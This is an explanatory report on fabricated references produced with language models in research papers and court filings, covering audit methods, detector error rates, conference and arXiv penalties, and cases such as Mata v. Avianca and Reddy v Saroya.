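Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews, told Retraction Watch that the audit letter gives too little detail about its methods. Mohammad Hosseini of Northwestern University objected that the audit gives passing mentions the same weight as references on which a paper's conclusions depend. He considers AI tools' inaccurate citations of real sources a bigger problem, and the audit does not count them.

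### Measuring the rise above the old error rate

The second estimate accounts for the errors that any matching program makes. Because these errors also occurred before language models, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* uses the earlier failure rate as a baseline and attributes the rise above it to language models.

The researchers collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers dated 2020 to 2025. The papers came from arXiv, the biology archive bioRxiv, the social science archive SSRN and a 10% sample of PubMed Central. Zhao, Wang and colleagues, in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, set out the matching rules. Two titles match if any of the following is true:

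- They differ by at most three single-character changes.
- The longer title begins or ends with the shorter one, which must have at least ten letters or digits.
- The difference between them is at most 10% of their combined length.

The second rule would accept "CheckIfExist" as a short form of Abbonato's title, which İlter's program would reject.

The share of references without a match fell as the researchers added further steps.

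| Step | Unmatched references |
|---|---|
| Search for the title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex | 4.9% |
| Remove references to non-academic documents | 2.33% |
| Extract garbled titles again and repeat the search | 1.54% |

More than half of the initial failures therefore involved documents that scholarly indexes do not aim to cover. Another 0.8 percentage points came from badly extracted titles, which searching more databases would not have fixed. Only the remaining 1.54% could be fabrications or academic works missing from both indexes. The researchers then searched Google Scholar for these and accepted any that had a record there or that several papers cite.

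For the references that remained, they estimated the following equation:

U = α + ε(month) + γ(venue) + error

U is 1 if a reference has no match and 0 if it has one. γ is the usual failure rate for the journal or conference that the reference names, so a shift towards poorly indexed journals is not mistaken for fabrication. ε is the rise since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and is used as the estimated share of fabricated references.

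If 300 of every 100,000 references had no match in November 2022 and 690 had none in August 2025, the excess would be 390, or 0.39%. An unmatched reference from August 2025 would then have a 57% chance (390 ÷ 690) of being fabricated. An editor who accused every author of an unmatched reference would be wrong 43% of the time, but the estimate of 390 doesn't require knowing which references are fabricated.

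| Archive | Estimated fabricated share, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The researchers estimate 146,932 fabricated references in the four archives for all of 2025. Their data ended in August, so they projected the last four months by assuming exponential growth.

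To test the method, eight students searched by hand, without language models, for 100 unmatched references from each archive. In all four archives, the share they judged fabricated matched the method's prediction within the margin of error, which is around ten percentage points either way for samples of 100.

The baseline could still be slightly wrong. A paper from August 2025 may cite works only a few months old, which an index may not yet include, while the works cited in 2022 have had years to be added. This would inflate the excess, although the Google Scholar search should catch many recent works.

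Other choices push the estimate down. The researchers left out the 18.2% of references that give no title, and they accepted any reference with a real title, even if its authors were invented. They consider their total a lower bound, and the second choice alone probably leaves many faulty references out of the count.

### What moderators and reviewers let through

arXiv's moderators decide whether a submission belongs on the site, often from little more than its title and abstract. They do not routinely check its references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* compares the papers they accepted with 30,981 that they rejected between January 2022 and August 2025. By the end of that period, the estimated fabricated share was 2.2% in rejected papers, several times the share in accepted ones. Moderators were therefore removing some fabricated references along with otherwise weak papers, but an estimated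 78.8% still reached the site.

Journals did little better at catching fabricated references. The researchers checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had contained unmatched references, and estimated that 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there. Reviewers may not have caught all of the other 14.7%, since authors also drop references when they shorten or rewrite a passage.

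A survey by Xu and colleagues suggests why. Of 30 researchers who review papers, 23 said they do not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fabricated reference in a submission. The sample was small and made up of volunteers, so these shares are unreliable estimates for reviewers in general.

Prestigious journals offer only limited protection against fabricated references. In PubMed Central, journals in the top tenth by citation impact had markedly lower rates, and those in the bottom tenth had markedly higher ones. In between, the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24% without a clear trend. A vetted collection that admitted only well-cited journals would still contain many papers with fabricated references.

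Editors also cannot concentrate on a few bad papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references are unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half are unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Invented references often name real people, usually prominent ones, so confirming that an author exists is weak evidence that the cited work does.

### Two audits that relied on hand searches

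Xu and colleagues also audited 56,381 papers from 2020 to 2025 from eight leading conferences, four in machine learning and artificial intelligence and four in computer security. The papers contain 2.2 million references. The program from their chatbot test flagged 2,530 references for which it found no sufficiently similar title. Sixteen assistants then searched for each one by hand, which took about a month in total.

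| What the assistants found | References |
|---|---|
| A real academic work | 1,301 |
| A website, blog or other non-academic source | 490 |
| A real work with seriously wrong details | 136 |
| No trace of the work | 603 |

The program wrongly flagged fewer than one in a thousand sound references, but fabrication was so rare in these papers that only 24% of the references it flagged were untraceable.

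Between 2020 and 2024, an average of 0.89% of papers each year contained an untraceable or seriously wrong reference, compared with 1.61% in 2025. If the earlier rate is a fair baseline, more than half of the 2025 cases would have occurred without any new cause. One untraceable reference predates ChatGPT. A paper at the USENIX Security conference in August 2022 cites "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" from the 2021 proceedings of another conference, but those proceedings contain no such paper.

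The computing education audit, *Testing Our Foundations*, is stricter. It counts a reference as hallucinated only if a detail is demonstrably false, such as an impossible page range, and not if details are merely missing. The researchers selected 464 suspicious references from the 113,588 in papers published since 2021 and confirmed 30 as hallucinated. These appeared in 14 papers, all from 2025 or 2026.

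At the field's largest conference, the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the number of fabricated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. Seven papers, or 2.3% of the 2026 proceedings, contained at least one. The real number may well be higher, because among references with no match in the publisher's own records, the team pursued only those that appeared to cite a computing education venue. They would not have checked an invented psychology article, for example.

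Only 13 of the 30 references were entirely invented. The other 17 paired a real title with false authors, and sometimes a false year or venue. One of these credits "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be" to three prominent researchers who did not write it, but gives the correct DOI.

### Why the rates differ

| Audit | Papers covered | What it counts | Most recent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
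| Topaz's team in *The Lancet* | Biomedical, open access | References with a PubMed number whose title is in none of four databases | 0.36% of papers, early 2026 |
| *LLM hallucinations in the wild* | PubMed Central sample | Unmatched titles above the 2022 level | 0.27% of references, August 2025 |
| Xu and colleagues | Eight computing conferences | Untraceable or seriously wrong references, after hand searches | 1.61% of papers, 2025 |
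| *Testing Our Foundations* | One education conference | References with demonstrably false details, after hand searches | 2.3% of papers, 2026 |

The first two rates use different units, although they look similar. Topaz's team found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. If those papers had about 39 checked references each, the average for the whole audit, then about 0.013% of the references were fabricated. The other estimate for PubMed Central, 0.27%, is about twenty times as high. It includes 8,140 fabricated references for August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz's team found in more than three years.

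If the higher estimate is right, the *Lancet* audit caught only about one fabricated reference in twenty. Its restriction to PubMed numbers could explain much of the shortfall. The two methods also define fabrication differently. When a chatbot badly garbles the title of a real article, Topaz's filters are designed to treat this as an error, but the other method may count it as part of the excess. The true number is probably between the two estimates, and the students' hand check gives some reason to think it is nearer the higher one.

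The same finding can also sound more or less serious depending on whether it is counted by paper or by reference. Xu and colleagues' 603 untraceable references affect 0.86% of papers but make up 0.03% of references. The share of papers matters to conferences that reject whole papers, while the share of references is the base rate for checking individual references.

How an audit defines a fabricated reference can affect its count just as much. The other three audits check for titles that do not exist, so they would miss most or all of the 17 references in the computing education audit that have real titles and false authors. Counting only invented titles would reduce that audit's total from 30 to 13.

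*LLM hallucinations in the wild* finds the highest rates of hallucinated references in computer science and the social sciences, where researchers also use language models heavily for writing. Such references have risen steeply in language technology. *HalluCitation Matters* reports nearly 300 papers with hallucinated references at the field's three main conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at EMNLP 2025.

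Different methods can produce very different rates, even for the same conferences. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) cites an automated count by Russinovich and colleagues, who found at least two probably fabricated references in about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security in 2025. That is about three times the share that Xu and colleagues found at their eight conferences that year, even though Xu's count included papers with only one bad reference. *Instrument Effects* warns that automated checkers can give a real but poorly indexed work the same score as an invented one, so hand searches might remove part of the difference.

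### What an audit cannot trace

A published reference does not show how it was made. The author may have asked a chatbot, used a search tool, copied another paper's bibliography or invented the cited work. Topaz's team also names paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, as a possible source. In 2025, one surgical journal published 11 papers with the same two core authors. Those papers contained 15 fabricated references on subjects as unrelated as gene editing and gut bacteria.

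The evidence that language models drive the increase is strong but indirect. Across arXiv's subfields, estimated AI use in writing correlates with the share of references that are fabricated (r = 0.44), and individual papers with more signs of AI writing also have more fabricated references. But heavy users of AI may differ in other ways, such as being less experienced or working faster.

The timing is harder to explain. Topaz's team points out that journals take 100 to 200 days to publish a submission, so papers written with chatbots would have begun appearing in large numbers in mid-2024. But fabricated references on arXiv also began their steepest rise in mid-2024, and arXiv has no such delay. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* instead suggests that the cause is newer tools that search the web and assemble citations automatically. If so, access to search did not solve the problem. However,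 the audit has no record of which tools the authors used.

The audits cannot show whether an allowlist would have prevented the fabricated references they found, because none of them compares papers written under an allowlist with papers written without one. An allowlist in one writing assistant would not help an author who pastes in references from another. Topaz told 林 that his interest in the subject began when a chatbot added an invented reference to a commentary it was polishing for him. He missed it when he checked the references, but a journal editor caught it. A closed allowlist in the chatbot or a check of the final draft might have stopped it, and an audit would not distinguish between the two.

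Some faulty references come from the kind of record an allowlist would trust. Xu and colleagues found 16 papers that cite the machine learning paper AugMix under a wrong title, and traced the error to the citation button on OpenReview, which hosts the paper. Software that prints references from a stored record would have copied the same mistake. The computing education team found 229 references that looked wrong in the publisher's data but were correct in the printed papers.

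### What a strict allowlist would have excluded

The audits provide a way to estimate how many real works an allowlist would exclude, because a list built from a database would exclude any reference that has no match in it.

| List | References it would refuse | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed | About 23% | Biomedical papers |
| ACM Digital Library | About 65% | Computing education papers |
| Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex | About 4% | Papers in four archives |

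The first two figures are upper estimates, because software sometimes fails to link a reference to a work that is in the database. Most of the references without a PubMed number point to websites, books and reports. In the computing education audit, 73,968 of 113,588 references had no match among publications of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the field's main publisher. An allowlist limited to ACM publications would therefore exclude most of what computing education papers cite.

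The third figure is the original 4.9% minus the 0.8 points that came from badly extracted titles. A few of these references are fabricated, but the great majority must be real, since most of the papers date from before the sharp rise. The references include theses, government reports, datasets and news articles, all of which the audit classed as non-academic.

Outside SSRN, between 0.2% and 0.4% of references were fabricated in August 2025. An allowlist built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex would therefore have rejected roughly ten to twenty real works for every fabricated one. The ratio may be lower for some archives, because the 4% used to calculate it is an average over all four. For a PubMed allowlist applied to PubMed Central, the ratio would be about 85 to one.

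A broader list would exclude far fewer real sources, but it would no longer be vetted if it admitted anything on the web. The search by Xu and colleagues, which included the open web, missed only 1,791 real sources among 2.2 million references, or 0.08%.

Social scientists and legal scholars would probably also lose more real sources than physicists or biologists, even under a very large allowlist. Zhao and colleagues plot the monthly share of references that remained unmatched even after the Google Scholar search. The plots' scales reach about 0.7% for arXiv and 0.35% for bioRxiv and PubMed Central, but 5.5% for SSRN. After subtracting the estimated fabrications, real but unmatched references make up at most roughly 0.3% for arXiv and perhaps as much as 3.6% for SSRN.

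None of the audits reports a separate rate for each language, but Zhao and colleagues noticed real articles from non-English journals among the unmatched references in PubMed Central, some with titles in the original language and others in translation. To avoid counting these as fabricated, they excluded every reference to a journal or other venue that had appeared fewer than ten times in their data before 2023. An allowlist would have to reject such references unless someone added the journals by hand.

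## Screening by conferences and preprint archives

Several computer science conferences and the preprint archive arXiv now penalise authors for fabricated references. Some only reject the paper, while others also bar its authors from submitting again for a year or more. The programs that flag suspicious references are often wrong. In three screenings with published counts, people who checked the flags by hand cleared between 38% and 90% of them. These checkers also make mistakes, and at least one real paper appears on a public list of hallucinated references.

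### ACL 2026 rejects over 100 accepted papers

The annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) is a leading conference on language technology. Reviewers for the 2026 meeting found non-existent references in many submissions, and those papers were rejected as a result.

According to a statement by the four ACL 2026 chairs, a second check used an automated system to search the final versions of accepted papers for possible problems. The chairs and senior area chairs then reviewed every flagged citation to confirm that the cited work did not exist. They used automation at this stage because the papers no longer had to remain anonymous.

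The chairs rejected all of the more than 100 accepted papers that failed the check, whether a person or a language model had written the faulty reference. The statement mentions no appeal. According to an update, affected papers must go through the normal resubmission process, so authors could not keep their place by correcting a reference.

The chairs do not say which system they used or how many of its flags they dismissed. One of them, David Jurgens, developed HalRef, which wrongly flagged 75% of the sound references in the test reported in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*. If ACL used a similar tool, honest authors depended almost entirely on the hand check to clear them.

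*HalluCitation Matters*, published in the proceedings of the same conference, gives the kind of figures that the statement lacks. Its program searched 17,842 papers from ACL and two related conferences, NAACL and EMNLP, and flagged references in 2,950 of them. The researchers then checked these papers by hand and confirmed that 295 contained at least one hallucinated reference.

| Flagged references in a paper | Papers | Papers with a confirmed hallucinated reference |
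|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,256 | 123 (5%) |
| 2 | 526 | 76 (14%) |
| 3 | 91 | 37 (41%) |
| 4 or more | 77 | 59 (77%) |

A conference that automatically rejected every paper with four or more flags would have wrongly rejected 18 papers and missed 236 of the 295. Chairs can use the number of flags to decide which papers to check first, but not as a substitute for checking them.

The researchers oppose immediate penalties, partly because authors can copy a fabricated reference from a database without using a language model. Google Scholar, for example, listed a nonexistent ACL 2024 paper on "distraction-based attack prompts". The researchers concede that authors who copy such entries have not consulted the original source. They would still rather give authors a tool to check references before submission and let them correct published papers, which ACL's online archive already allows.

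### Security conferences and the case for rejection

Some conferences check references before they accept a paper. In *Is This the Real Life?*, Stringhini and Blackburn describe running their checker, Hallucinator, as chairs of two conferences. They also give figures for USENIX Security.

| Conference | Submissions | Papers with fabricated references |
|---|---|---|
| ACSAC 2025 (computer security) | 408 | 8 (2.0%) |
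| ICWSM 2026, January round (social media research) | 298 | 11 (3.7%) |
| USENIX Security 2026, first round | 1,181 | 21 (1.8%) |

Chairs of ICWSM and ACSAC looked up each flagged reference from their conferences in Google Scholar. One fabricated ICWSM reference was so plausible that its named author, another chair of the conference, had to check their own publication record. All eight ACSAC papers had several fabricated references, and the chairs rejected them.

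Stringhini and Blackburn consider any hallucinated reference misconduct. They argue that letting authors replace the reference is not enough, because the claim it was supposed to support stays in the paper. This is a good argument against changing only the bibliography, but a weaker one against a correction that also requires authors to find real support for the claim or delete it.

### ICLR and NeurIPS

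The best-known findings about the machine learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS came from GPTZero, which sells a detector for hallucinated citations. In December 2025, GPTZero ran its detector on 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. The detector flagged 90, and human checkers confirmed that 50 of those contained at least one hallucinated citation. That is 17% of the sample, far above the rates at the security conferences, but the rate across all ICLR submissions may differ if the sample was not random.

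A month later, *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* listed 100 references from just over 50 papers. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues had scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS accepted. They state that their detector catches 99 of 100 flawed citations and that false alarms are more common than misses, but they do not give the false alarm rate.

GPTZero had a commercial interest in these results. Its own staff decided which flags were correct, and the article promotes the detector to authors, reviewers and editors. Fortune (2026) reported that ICLR had hired the company to check future submissions. ICLR treats hallucinated references as a violation of its code of ethics and has rejected papers that contain them.

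An outside check by Stringhini and Blackburn suggests that most of GPTZero's NeurIPS list is right. Hallucinator flagged 172 of the 2,649 references in 50 of the listed papers, and they confirmed 107 as hallucinated. Of these, 71 were among GPTZero's 100 and 36 were not on its list. Of GPTZero's other 29, authors had already corrected 26 in the proceedings, and Hallucinator misread the titles of the remaining three.

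Of the 65 false flags, 32 came from misread PDF text and 23 from mismatched author lists. Some mismatches involved book chapters that a database listed under the book's editor, or company reports such as the one on GPT-4. The other ten were for real works that none of the databases held, including old papers and datasets.

Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) report a much higher rate in *Phantom References*. They ran their program, RefChecker, on accepted papers from ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and USENIX Security. About one in twenty NeurIPS and USENIX Security papers from 2025 had at least two likely hallucinated references. GPTZero's list covers only about one in a hundred NeurIPS papers, but the company says it published just 100 of the hundreds of hallucinated citations it found. False alarms may account for some of the remaining difference, since RefChecker flagged half of the sound references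 in the GESIS test.

One of these scans cost about four cents per paper. At that price, scanning every paper accepted at NeurIPS 2025 would cost a little over $200, so most of the cost is in the hand checks.

NeurIPS has been less strict than ACL. Its board said it was monitoring how authors use language models. The blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) took this as a sign that the board was unsure what to do. The 26 corrected references show that at least some authors could repair their papers after acceptance.

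### When does an error count as a fabrication?

GPTZero and the two research teams use different definitions, so a reference can be hallucinated under one and merely careless under another.

| Fault | GPTZero | Russinovich and colleagues | *HalluCitation Matters* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real title, invented authors | Counts | Counts | Counts only if another detail is also wrong |
| First name guessed from an initial | Counts | Does not count | Does not count |
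| Paraphrased title, other details correct | Counts | Probably does not count | Does not count |
| Wrong venue, other details correct | Counts if it looks like a model's invention | Does not count | Does not count |

GPTZero's broad definition covers errors that the company considers common in model output and rare in human writing. A guessed first name may be good evidence that a model wrote the reference, but a reader can still find the cited paper, so the error is a poor reason to reject a submission for citing a nonexistent source.

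A person, rather than a model, could have made some of the errors on the list. One entry combines the title of a paper on recommendation systems with the authors, year and conference of an unrelated paper by Kingma and Ba. Someone could have made this error by pasting the wrong title into a bibliography file.

GPTZero's page includes only one reply from authors, about a paper on a system called AutoSciDACT. They said that a mistake had occurred in generating the reference and that they had meant to cite "Mine your own view", a real 2021 preprint. The printed reference had the right first author but the wrong title and an arXiv number belonging to an unrelated paper. GPTZero added the reply and kept the entry. The flag was fair, because a reader could not have found the intended paper from the printed details.

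### Wrongful flags

GPTZero's list includes a reference in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2025). The reference gives four authors, a title about shallow neural networks and the note "preprint, 2024". GPTZero matched the authors to a different paper, found no work with that title and called the reference hallucinated.

*Optimization and Generalization of Gradient Descent for Shallow ReLU Networks* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a real paper, and its title and four authors match the citation. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* received the manuscript in November 2024 and published it in January 2026, the month GPTZero released its list. Two of its authors, Yunwen Lei and Yiming Ying, also co-wrote the NeurIPS paper, so they had cited their own unpublished work. The NeurIPS paper described the cited paper's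 main result correctly.

GPTZero's page still lists the reference and includes no reply from these authors. The mistake has also entered the research literature, where *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classifies all 100 references as fabricated. GPTZero warns that unpublished works may be impossible to find online. Its human check did not prevent this error, but a message to the authors probably would have.

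EMNLP 2026 arranged for GPTZero to check every reference in every submission, with senior committee members reviewing the references it flags. According to GPTZero's announcement, a paper with "any unverifiable reference" may be rejected, and all its authors may be barred from submitting to EMNLP in 2026 and 2027. The announcement doesn't mention asking authors for proof first. If the committee applies that wording literally, it will treat a missing record as proof of fabrication, and a citation to an unpublished manuscript could get every co-author barred for up to two years.

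The penalty also does not depend on how many references are bad. One NeurIPS paper accounts for 13 of the 100 entries on GPTZero's list, while many other papers have only one.

İlter made a larger mistake and corrected it himself. In January 2026, he reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers were "phantoms". After a reader questioned the figure, he traced 731 of his 939 phantoms to references in the papers' source files. None of the 731 was fabricated, and 652 led directly to the cited work. His first program had also extracted no citations from 16 of the papers, so it missed nine of the 13 fabricated references he eventually found.

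### A year's suspension from arXiv

In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year suspension for authors who submit unchecked output from a language model, including hallucinated references. The Next Web calls it the first formal penalty of its kind from a major preprint platform. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, explained the terms to CERN Courier (2026) in July:

- **Proof:** arXiv requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". Examples include citations to papers that do not exist and instructions that a chatbot left in the text.
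- **Detection:** arXiv uses an algorithm to find suspect papers, and readers can report papers that it missed.
- **Responsibility:** all co-authors normally share the blame, unless someone added them without their consent. For teams of thousands, arXiv leaves it to the collaboration to identify and punish the member responsible, whom arXiv may also suspend.
- **Return:** a suspended author can ask for reinstatement after the year. In some cases, arXiv then accepts only work that has passed peer review, typically until the author has submitted three such papers.

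Sigurðsson describes this as stricter enforcement of existing rules. The standard of proof is much higher than EMNLP's. Failing to find a manuscript online would not meet it, and neither would a small error, which Tay distinguishes from a fabricated reference. *Testing Our Foundations* gives an example of stronger evidence: a reference with a real title, entirely wrong authors and a starting page on which no paper in that volume begins.

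Even a clearly fabricated reference does not always prove that the author used a model, as the false Google Scholar entry shows. arXiv could reduce the risk of wrongly suspending authors by first asking them where they found the reference.

arXiv does not appear to have published the number of suspensions, so the effect of the policy is unknown. Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) welcomed the policy but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. Most fabricated references had passed arXiv's moderation before the announcement. Sigurðsson says that finding tools is less of a problem than testing them and putting them into use, because they soon become outdated as AI changes and authors adapt.

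### Requiring an identifier for every reference

No conference or archive appears to have tried a closed allowlist. A simple version would require every reference to have an identifier that resolves, such as a DOI or arXiv number.

This rule alone would miss many fabricated references. At least 15 of the 100 references on GPTZero's list have an arXiv number that leads to a real paper, usually on a different subject. Comparing the titles would expose most of these, but it would be less reliable for the two fabricated references in İlter's audit that give the correct arXiv number of the work they distort.

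The rule would also exclude real sources. In İlter's 50 surveys, 340 of the 9,281 references, or 3.7%, were to websites, software, datasets, theses, technical reports and similar material, much of which has no DOI or arXiv number. Surveys of language models mostly cite recent papers, so the share would probably be much higher in history or law. The rule would burden authors who cite old books or research in languages other than English, because of the gaps in Crossref that Abbonato describes. The manuscript by Lei and colleagues would have failed too, because the reference gave no identifier.

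Authors can get DOIs for their own software and data by depositing them in a public archive, as İlter did with his audit code on Zenodo. They usually cannot do this for someone else's out-of-print book or a thesis that exists only in a university library. A conference could accept a library catalogue entry or a scan of the title page instead, but someone would have to check it by hand.

The blog post *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references* suggests replacing long reference lists with an archived record of the author's literature search and the documents it retrieved. Each paper would then have its own small vetted collection, which could include a thesis or an unpublished manuscript if the author had a copy. Copyright could prevent authors from sharing many of these documents, so reviewers might still have to look for them elsewhere.

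## Court cases over fabricated citations

A search of almost any legal database would have exposed the invented decisions in *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York lawsuit that made the problem famous. In two federal appeals, lawyers attributed invented quotations to real decisions, an error the courts addressed in 2026. Neither an allowlist nor a check that the cases exist would catch this error, because the decisions are real. In Alberta, the courts had told parties which sources to rely on, but a lawyer still filed an argument that cited seven non-existent cases, and his opponent had to identify them as fake.

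### Decisions that never existed

In *Mata*, an airline asked the court to dismiss a personal injury claim, and the plaintiff's lawyers used ChatGPT to research their response. Their brief cited seven nonexistent cases, according to a later federal appeals decision, *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026). For one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, the brief listed a real judge, Patrick Higginbotham, on the panel and gave the volume and page of a different case.

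Looking up only the volume and page would have found a real decision, but comparing the names would have revealed the problem at once. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) recommends CourtListener's free lookup for errors of this kind. The public web page handles one citation at a time, which would have been enough for seven cases.

A closed allowlist would also have kept out the invented cases, but it might have excluded real ones that the lawyers needed. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions about AI errors, they said they used ChatGPT because their firm's limited research subscription made it hard to find federal precedents. That subscription was in effect an allowlist of vetted cases with low coverage.

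When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the plaintiff's lawyers submitted supposed copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had written those as well, and they contained more invented citations. Judge P. Kevin Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, fined them and their firm $5,000, and made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a false opinion.

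### Invented quotations from real decisions

Elrod, chief judge of the Fifth Circuit (the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi), wrote that by 2026 the problem often took the form of false quotations or false statements of law attributed to real cases. In *Fletcher*, a dispute over credit reporting, the court listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in a reply brief by the lawyer Heather Hersh.

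The brief attributed 15 of the quotations to nine court decisions, including four to *Fox v. Vice*, a Supreme Court case from 2011. All nine decisions are real and have pages on CourtListener. Both an existence check and an allowlist of federal case law would have passed them.

The brief cited one of the nine as *In re Deepwater Horizon*, but CourtListener lists it as *Freeh v. Lake Eugenie Land & Development*. A checker that compared names could have flagged this correct citation to a real case and missed the two invented quotations attached to it.

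Four of the five other misstatements concerned real decisions. Three cited a case for a point that the court could not find in it, and one said that *Lewis v. Brown & Root* had reversed a sanctions award that it had affirmed. The fifth misstatement was a claim that an opponent had never served a motion that it had served, and the sixteenth quotation attributed invented words to that opponent's brief. A list of approved legal authorities does not cover errors about the lawsuit itself, because the evidence is in the case file.

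A support check could easily have caught the invented quotations, since software only has to search each opinion for the quoted words. Whole invented sentences should be easier to catch than the small wording changes that GPT-5 mostly found in the test by Liu and colleagues. A drafting system in which software copies every quotation from its source would have prevented the invented ones.

Hersh first told the court that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". She later named six services: Google Scholar, CourtListener, Justia, FindLaw, Casetext and vLex. The judges went through the case summaries on CourtListener, Justia and FindLaw and found none of the quotations. Casetext and vLex are generative AI products, but the court did not establish whether either had produced the errors. It concluded that Hersh had used AI for most or all of the brief and had not checked any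 of it.

She had to pay $2,500. The court said it would probably have imposed a lesser sanction if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. Three appeals judges and their staff had traced 21 errors and then searched several websites for an explanation, and the amount does not reflect that work.

### A draft from a legal publisher's tool

The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) is closer to a test of the allowlist, because the lawyer, Steven Howe, had used CoCounsel, an AI product from the publisher of Westlaw. Howe was the court-appointed lawyer for a man appealing his sentence for drug offences. The judges became suspicious when they saw that the file containing Howe's main brief was named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

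The judges found three quotations that do not appear in the sources cited for them, though all three sources are real. One was attributed to the official commentary on the federal sentencing guidelines, and the others to *United States v. Washington* and *United States v. Anthony*. The judges also searched for similar wording elsewhere and found none, so a mix-up of sources was unlikely.

The brief also misstated both rulings. It said the court in *Washington* had reversed a sentence increase for playing a leading role in a crime, but the court had upheld it. The court in *Anthony* did set aside such an increase, but the issue was how to count the participants. Howe's brief quoted that court as finding no evidence that the defendant had directed others, although the defendant had admitted doing so.

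An allowlist without a support check could produce these errors, but the opinion does not establish how much CoCounsel drew on Westlaw's collection when it wrote the draft. Howe said that a staff member had uploaded documents from the trial court and had the program write a first version, which he then worked on for six hours. He conceded that AI had produced the three quotations. CoCounsel may have retrieved *Washington* and misread it, which would point to faulty reasoning about an approved source. Or it may have written the sentence from memory and attached a real case, which would mean that the vetted collection had played little part.

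The court cited the test by Magesh and colleagues as a warning that tools from trusted providers can also be wrong. It held that citing real authorities did not excuse Howe. He received no pay for the appeal. The court removed him from the case, ordered new briefs from a replacement, and sent the opinion to its chief judge for possible discipline and to the state bar. His client, who had no part in the error, had to wait longer for a decision on his sentence.

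Courts have been more forgiving when the vetted source was at fault. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a California case from January 2026, a lawyer's declaration cited a nonexistent Wisconsin criminal case. The judge attributed the mistake to reliance on Bloomberg Law, a commercial research service, and denied sanctions because it was neither reckless nor in bad faith. It is unclear from Charlotin's short entry whether the false citation was in Bloomberg's records or in text generated by an AI feature. Either way, the lawyer had used the kind of source an allowlist would approve, and an independent lookup might have caught the error.

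### Alberta's list of acceptable sources

In October 2023, Alberta's three courts issued a joint notice about language models. The courts told parties to rely only on authoritative sources of law, such as official court websites, well-known commercial publishers and public services like CanLII, a free database of Canadian law. The notice was an allowlist of places to find law rather than a list of individual cases.

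It also called for a "human in the loop". Parties were to check AI-generated references against trusted databases and confirm that their content was accurate (Hamilton, 2025, *The Alberta Court of Appeal Weighs in on the use of AI*). A separate rule for appeals required a table of authorities with a link to each one, or a copy where no link was available. Alberta therefore had both a closed allowlist and a duty of open verification, at least on paper.

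Fourteen months later, the lead lawyer for one side in *Reddy v Saroya* filed a factum, the Canadian term for a written argument on appeal. A contractor had drafted it with a language model but had assured the lawyer otherwise. The factum included no links to the cases it cited, or copies of them. Nearly half the cases in its table of authorities, seven in all, did not exist. Six of the seven were supposedly decisions of the Alberta Court of Appeal itself.

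The opposing lawyer discovered this after a long search. He contacted the lead lawyer, who suggested that typing errors might explain the missing cases and showed no urgency, although the opposing lawyer's factum was due within days. The opposing lawyer had to use part of that factum to report the false citations. The lead lawyer asked for permission to correct his own factum more than a week after the opposing lawyer filed. His corrected version also added new arguments, so the opposing lawyer had to respond again.

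In *Reddy v Saroya* (2026), the Alberta Court of Appeal ordered the lead lawyer to pay C$17,550 plus tax personally. His opponent had claimed C$68,266, but the court awarded only enough to cover the extra work caused by the false citations and the expanded factum. It rejected the defence of "mere inadvertence", reasoning that the non-existent cases would have been discovered immediately if the lawyer had followed the rule on links.

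That is probably right, but the court could have enforced the same rule when the factum arrived. A clerk could have seen without a legal database that the table of authorities had no links. The clerk could also have checked the six decisions attributed to the Court of Appeal against the court's own records. The notice and the rule had no effect on this factum until an opponent did the checking they required of its author.

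Opposing lawyers do not always report fabricated citations. The ABA Journal describes a hearing in which an appellate judge criticised a lawyer for failing to report fictitious citations in the other side's brief. The lawyer would have noticed them by reading the brief and looking up the cases.

### What the case database counts

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, had identified 2,334 cases involving hallucinated material by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Eleven months earlier, the total was 712, according to *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Law, 2025).

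Charlotin labels each case by type of error, and one decision can involve several types. The table covers the 50 most recent decisions in the database when it held 912 cases. They date from 9 to 23 January 2026.

| Type of error | Decisions out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Invented case | 47 |
| Misrepresented law | 16 |
| False quotation from a case | 10 |
| Overturned case presented as current law | 2 |

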